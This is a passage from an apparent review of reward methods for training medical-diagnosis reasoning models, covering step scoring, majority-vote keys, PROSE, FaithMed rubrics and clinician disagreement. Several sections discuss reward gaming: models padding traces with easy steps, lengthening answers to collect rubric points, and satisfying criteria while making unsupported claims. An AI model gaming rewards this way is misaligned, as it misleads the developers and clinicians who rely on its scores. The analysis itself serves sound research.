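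The scoring model's medical knowledge made little difference. Replacing the 3-billion-parameter scorer with a general model or a medical model of 32 billion parameters raised the average only from 24.7 to about 25.2. Miao and colleagues take this as evidence that the scorer doesn't need to be a medical expert model. The small gain also suggests that the score depends mostly on whether a text points toward the diagnosis, and much less on whether the text is true. The false sentence "Low ACTH causes the dark skin of Addison disease" would probably raise the score because it names the right disease.

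The researchers also report a correlation of 0.98 between the reward for summaries and diagnostic accuracy over 180 training steps. Both rose during training, so a high correlation was likely anyway. They acknowledge that the reward can reproduce the scoring model's clinical blind spots, and no clinicians judged the quality of the reasoning.

### A right diagnosis after a poor work-up

A trace can reach the recorded diagnosis through steps that few doctors would accept. It could include no alternatives to Addison disease, place an abdominal scan before a cortisol test, or omit the question of whether the patient had recently stopped taking steroids. The final diagnosis would still match, so neither rollouts nor likelihood scores would reliably penalize these flaws.

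When a case comes with recorded reasoning, as in MedCaseReasoning, steps can be checked against that reasoning as well as the answer. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) did this for open-ended questions about medical images. GPT-5-mini marked each sentence of a model's reasoning valid if the sentence agreed with the reference reasoning or helped to reach the recorded answer. The second condition allows for sound reasoning that differs from the reference. However, a sentence can meet it just by naming the answer, so the condition may let some unsound steps through.

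Their training method punishes early mistakes most. When the final answer is wrong, the penalty for an invalid step k out of K is multiplied by

exp(1 − (k − 1)/(K − 1)).

In a trace of five steps, the factor is 2.72 for the first step, 1.65 for the third and 1 for the last. When the final answer is right, the method doesn't single out invalid steps, so the false claim in the adrenal trace would only lower the trace's average step score.

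For one 8-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five unfamiliar test sets rose from 26.7% to 30.7%, and early reasoning failures fell from 58.6% to 13.4%. Part of the fall in failures may come from the model learning what the judge accepts, because Jung and colleagues used the same criteria to assign rewards and to analyze failures.

A cheaper method uses no judge. *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (Gulluk and Gevaert, 2026) converts each sentence into a vector and rewards reasoning whose sequence of vectors stays close to that of a model-written reference. Adding this reward raised mean accuracy on six sets of image questions from 65.9% to 68.9%. However, similarity to the reference is weak evidence that a sentence is true. "The pituitary releases too little ACTH" and "the pituitary releases more ACTH" share most of their words and could easily have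 similar vectors.

### Do reward models trained on exams transfer to clinical cases?

AgentClinic offers a partial test of whether a reward model trained on exam questions also recognizes good reasoning in cases without answer options. It is a simulated clinic in which a model questions a patient and orders tests. Yun and colleagues simplified its cases by giving the model all the findings at once and asking for a free-text diagnosis, which Gemini 2.0 Flash compared with the reference diagnosis. Some cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and others from MedQA.

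The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses when different reward models chose among 64 traces from Llama-3.1-8B, using either best-of-N or the hybrid, reward-weighted vote. Self-consistency scored 49.2% on the NEJM cases and 75.2% on the MedQA cases.

| Reward model | NEJM, best-of-N | NEJM, hybrid | MedQA, best-of-N | MedQA, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft rollout labels | 51.7 | 50.8 | 73.8 | 76.2 |
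| Hard rollout labels | 48.3 | 51.7 | 76.6 | 75.2 |
| MedS3 | 49.2 | 54.2 | 78.0 | 76.6 |
| Yun and colleagues | 57.5 | 53.3 | 76.6 | 77.1 |

Yun and colleagues' reward model, trained using a judge with documents, was clearly ahead in only one column, while MedS3's was slightly ahead in two. When each reward model was paired with its own team's fine-tuned answering model, MedS3 again did better on the NEJM cases with the hybrid method (55.0% against 52.5%) but worse on the MedQA cases (74.8% against 79.4%).

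Judging by the scores, there were only 120 NEJM cases, so the difference between 55.0% and 52.5% is three cases. Each percentage has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The results are compatible with some transfer from exam questions, but they're too noisy to rank the labeling methods.

MedS3 isn't a pure test of transfer from multiple choice either, because its training data included other kinds of tasks. Jiang and colleagues tested it on confirming rare diseases, which was not in that training data. Accuracy rose from 33.2% with one answer to 41.2% when the reward model chose among 32. They don't report a majority vote among the 32 answers for this task, so some of the gain may come from sampling more answers.

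All of these cases had a reference diagnosis. The reward models chose answers without it, but the researchers needed it to measure success. The tests therefore don't show how well step scores work in cases with no recorded diagnosis.

### Agreement in place of a key

When a case has no recorded answer, the simplest substitute is the model's own majority answer. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers an unlabeled question many times, the most common answer becomes a provisional answer key, and training rewards every response that matches it. The method has produced strong gains on mathematics problems.

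Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, found that it did little for medical multiple-choice questions. The model's answers became more alike, but its majority answers didn't become more accurate. To test whether medicine or the answer format was responsible, the researchers changed only the format of competition mathematics problems. Training steadily improved accuracy when answers were free-form, but with four options accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

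The likely reason is that wrong answers vary more when the model can write anything. Suppose the right answer is 12 and eight free responses are 7, 7, 7, 12, 9, 15, 20 and 31. The provisional key, 7, is wrong, but four responses (9, 15, 20 and 31) still correctly get zero. A question with four options has only three possible wrong answers. If six responses choose B, one chooses C and one chooses the right answer, A, only the response that chose C gets the correct reward.

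Fan and colleagues define the protection gap as the accuracy of the rewards minus the accuracy of the majority answers that serve as provisional keys. The gap was +0.246 with free-form answers and +0.001 with four options.

Step labels based on a majority answer would have a similar weakness, because if most rollouts make the same mistake, the steps leading to it get good labels. Free-text diagnoses should reduce the problem, but perhaps less than free numerical answers do. Wrong numbers can be almost anything, while rollouts that miss Addison disease may nearly all end with a diagnosis of depression. The experiment on answer formats used only mathematics, so it doesn't show how much free text helps in medicine.

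### Rewarding the weakest step

Fan and colleagues' alternative, PROSE, samples 32 responses to each unlabeled question and scores every step with Yun and colleagues' reward model instead of using agreement. A response's reward is its lowest step score, or zero if it has no readable answer. The answering model trains on these rewards and doesn't need the reward model afterward.

Training with PROSE raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on four medical datasets from 63.5% to 74.0%, while training on majority answers raised it to 67.1%. PROSE also did better than best-of-N, which uses the same reward model to choose among finished answers. With 16 answers per question, a majority vote from the PROSE-trained model was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 70.0% for best-of-N with the original model. For a smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, best-of-N did better, at 63.3% against 61.4%.

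Fan and colleagues got better accuracy by rewarding the lowest step score than by rewarding the mean. With the mean, the reward climbed almost to its maximum of 1, but accuracy fell to 0.9 points below that of the untrained model. With the lowest score, the reward stayed around 0.74 and accuracy rose by 8.5 points.

A model can raise a trace's mean score by adding easy steps. The adrenal trace in the earlier example had a mean score of 0.74, although its false step scored 0.15. Adding ten harmless statements that score 0.95 each would raise the mean to 0.88, but the minimum would stay at 0.15 because the false claim about ACTH would still be there.

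PROSE needs no labels for the questions it trains on, but it depends on exam keys indirectly, through the judge that labeled its reward model's training data. All four medical tests were multiple choice and scored only the answers, not the steps. PROSE could plausibly improve performance on open-ended cases, since its reward doesn't depend on answer options, but these experiments didn't test that.

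### Rubrics for individual steps

A rubric can replace the final answer as the standard for a step. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, worked with clinicians to write criteria for five parts of evidence-based medicine:

- **Ask:** turn the case into a clear clinical question.
- **Acquire:** search for relevant evidence.
- **Appraise:** judge whether the evidence is relevant and supports the claim.
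- **Apply:** connect the evidence with this patient.
- **Assess:** review the reasoning and the decision.

The criteria for a step depend on what the step does. A search, for example, gets a score for Acquire, and a final answer for Assess. For the adrenal patient, a search for "low sodium" should score lower than one for findings that distinguish primary from secondary adrenal failure. A judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and training compares each step with others taken in a similar situation.

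The team started with 26 criteria and tried them on 300 reasoning traces. A program merged criteria that gave nearly the same results, rewrote those that seldom applied, and removed those that traces met more than 95% or less than 5% of the time. After a medical expert's final edits, 15 remained. Removing criteria makes the rubric more efficient, but it could also drop an important one that traces nearly always meet, such as a rule against inventing test results.

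Training combined the step scores with a reward for the right final answer. These are the average accuracies on seven medical datasets:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Search, without further training | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Final answer plus one rubric score per trace | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Final answer plus rubric scores per step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

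A single rubric score for the whole trace added almost nothing, while scores for individual steps added 6.8 and 4.7 points. The reasoning also met more of the criteria. The larger model's score for appraising evidence rose from 26.1 to 48.5, and its score for reviewing the decision rose from 9.0 to 19.1, which is still low.

FaithMed is good evidence that attaching criteria to particular steps helps. It is weaker evidence for cases without a key, because every test question had a reference answer and the training rewarded reaching it. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that models may learn to satisfy the criteria while making unsupported claims.

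### Rubrics for questions with several good answers

Criteria can also be specific to one case. A rubric for the adrenal patient's next step might give 5 points for starting hydrocortisone at once if she gets worse, 3 for testing her cortisol and 2 for asking about recent steroid use. It might subtract 5 points for restricting her fluids, which treats SIADH but could be dangerous for her. The score is the total divided by 10, the maximum. A plan that meets the first two criteria scores 0.8, and the same plan with fluid restriction scores 0.3. A step's soft label could be the average score of its rollouts.

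Developers already use case-specific rubrics to train models for medical consultations, although the rewards are for whole replies. Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open general-purpose model, scored 23.0 on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Fine-tuning on sample consultations raised the score to 30.5. Reinforcement learning with a rubric prepared for each conversation raised it to 43.0, and a final stage with rubrics generated during training raised it to 46.0.

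One objection is that rubrics can reward style, especially length. If a judge scores each criterion separately and a program adds up the points, a model can gain by mentioning everything that might be on the list. Gemma-4-31B-IT trained this way wrote answers about twice as long as when it was trained with a single overall rating. It also scored higher on HealthBench Hard, 56.2 against 50.5, but after an adjustment for length it scored 3.8 against 31.9.

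An overall rating is one remedy, but it makes the reason for a score less clear. For step labels, a developer could instead keep the criteria separate and score each step only on the few that apply to it, as FaithMed does. Subtracting points for unsupported or irrelevant claims would also discourage padding.

Another objection is that the judge makes errors. Two residents checked the judge that Fang and colleagues used. They chose the same option as the judge in 80.7% of ratings and agreed with each other on 84.6% of the answers, so by that measure the judge was nearly as consistent with the physicians as they were with each other. But its tendency to accept wrong answers doesn't average out over many rollouts. Judging whether a reasoning step is sound is probably harder than matching diagnoses, so a developer should measure the judge's errors on steps directly.

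### When doctors disagree or the outcome is unknown

Clinicians may also disagree about the diagnosis itself. A majority vote would produce a key, but it would hide how close the vote was. A soft anchor keeps this information by giving each rollout the share of clinicians who support its diagnosis. If a share w of the clinicians favor primary adrenal insufficiency and the rest favor the secondary form, and a share p of rollouts end on the primary form and the rest on the secondary, the soft label is

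v = wp + (1 − w)(1 − p).

Suppose three of five clinicians favor the primary form, so w = 0.6, and a step raises p from 0.5 to 0.9. The label rises only from 0.50 to 0.58. If one of the three changes sides, w becomes 0.4 and the same step lowers the label from 0.50 to 0.42. When the panel is this divided, five opinions are too few to determine whether the step should raise or lower the label.

Another option is to label the trace once for each possible diagnosis and keep only the labels that agree. The earlier comparison of a correct and a wrong key for the adrenal question shows why this doesn't work well. One of the hard labels that agree marks the false claim about ACTH as good, and the ratio rule's labels never agree, so none of them are kept.

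A judge or a clinician can still label many of these steps by checking claims that don't depend on the disputed diagnosis. A step that says low ACTH causes dark skin is wrong whichever specialist is right about the patient, and so is a step that misquotes her potassium. But "the primary form is more likely" depends on the disputed diagnosis, so a developer can leave that step out of the training loss. The loss is a sum over steps, so leaving one out requires no other change.

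The judge shouldn't see a clinician's conclusion before it checks the steps. Fang and colleagues had seven models make a diagnosis, then suggested a wrong one, attributing it either to experienced clinicians or to neighbors without medical training. Final accuracy was 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points lower, depending on the model, when the suggestion was attributed to clinicians. The prompts also differed in other wording, but when the researchers changed only the description of the source for GPT-5-mini, accuracy was still lower with clinicians (64.9% versus 71.8%).

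When given written descriptions of five clinicians' opinions, the models were also more accurate as more of the clinicians supported the correct diagnosis, even when the majority opinion stayed the same. These experiments tested models making diagnoses, but a judge model could plausibly have the same tendency. Its step labels would then partly repeat the opinions in its prompt.

When a patient's outcome is unknown, later records sometimes supply evidence for labeling the steps, but that evidence has to distinguish between the possible diagnoses. If the adrenal patient improved on hydrocortisone, her improvement would support adrenal insufficiency but wouldn't show which form she had, because both forms respond to the drug. A high ACTH level measured before treatment would point to the primary form.

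Without such a result, the best conclusion may be that the diagnosis is still open. Scoring by final diagnosis works badly here. Fang and colleagues, for instance, counted an explicit refusal to choose as incorrect, which is reasonable when the answer is known. If nobody knows the answer, a rubric could instead give credit for naming both forms of adrenal insufficiency, asking for an ACTH measurement and treating the patient safely in the meantime.
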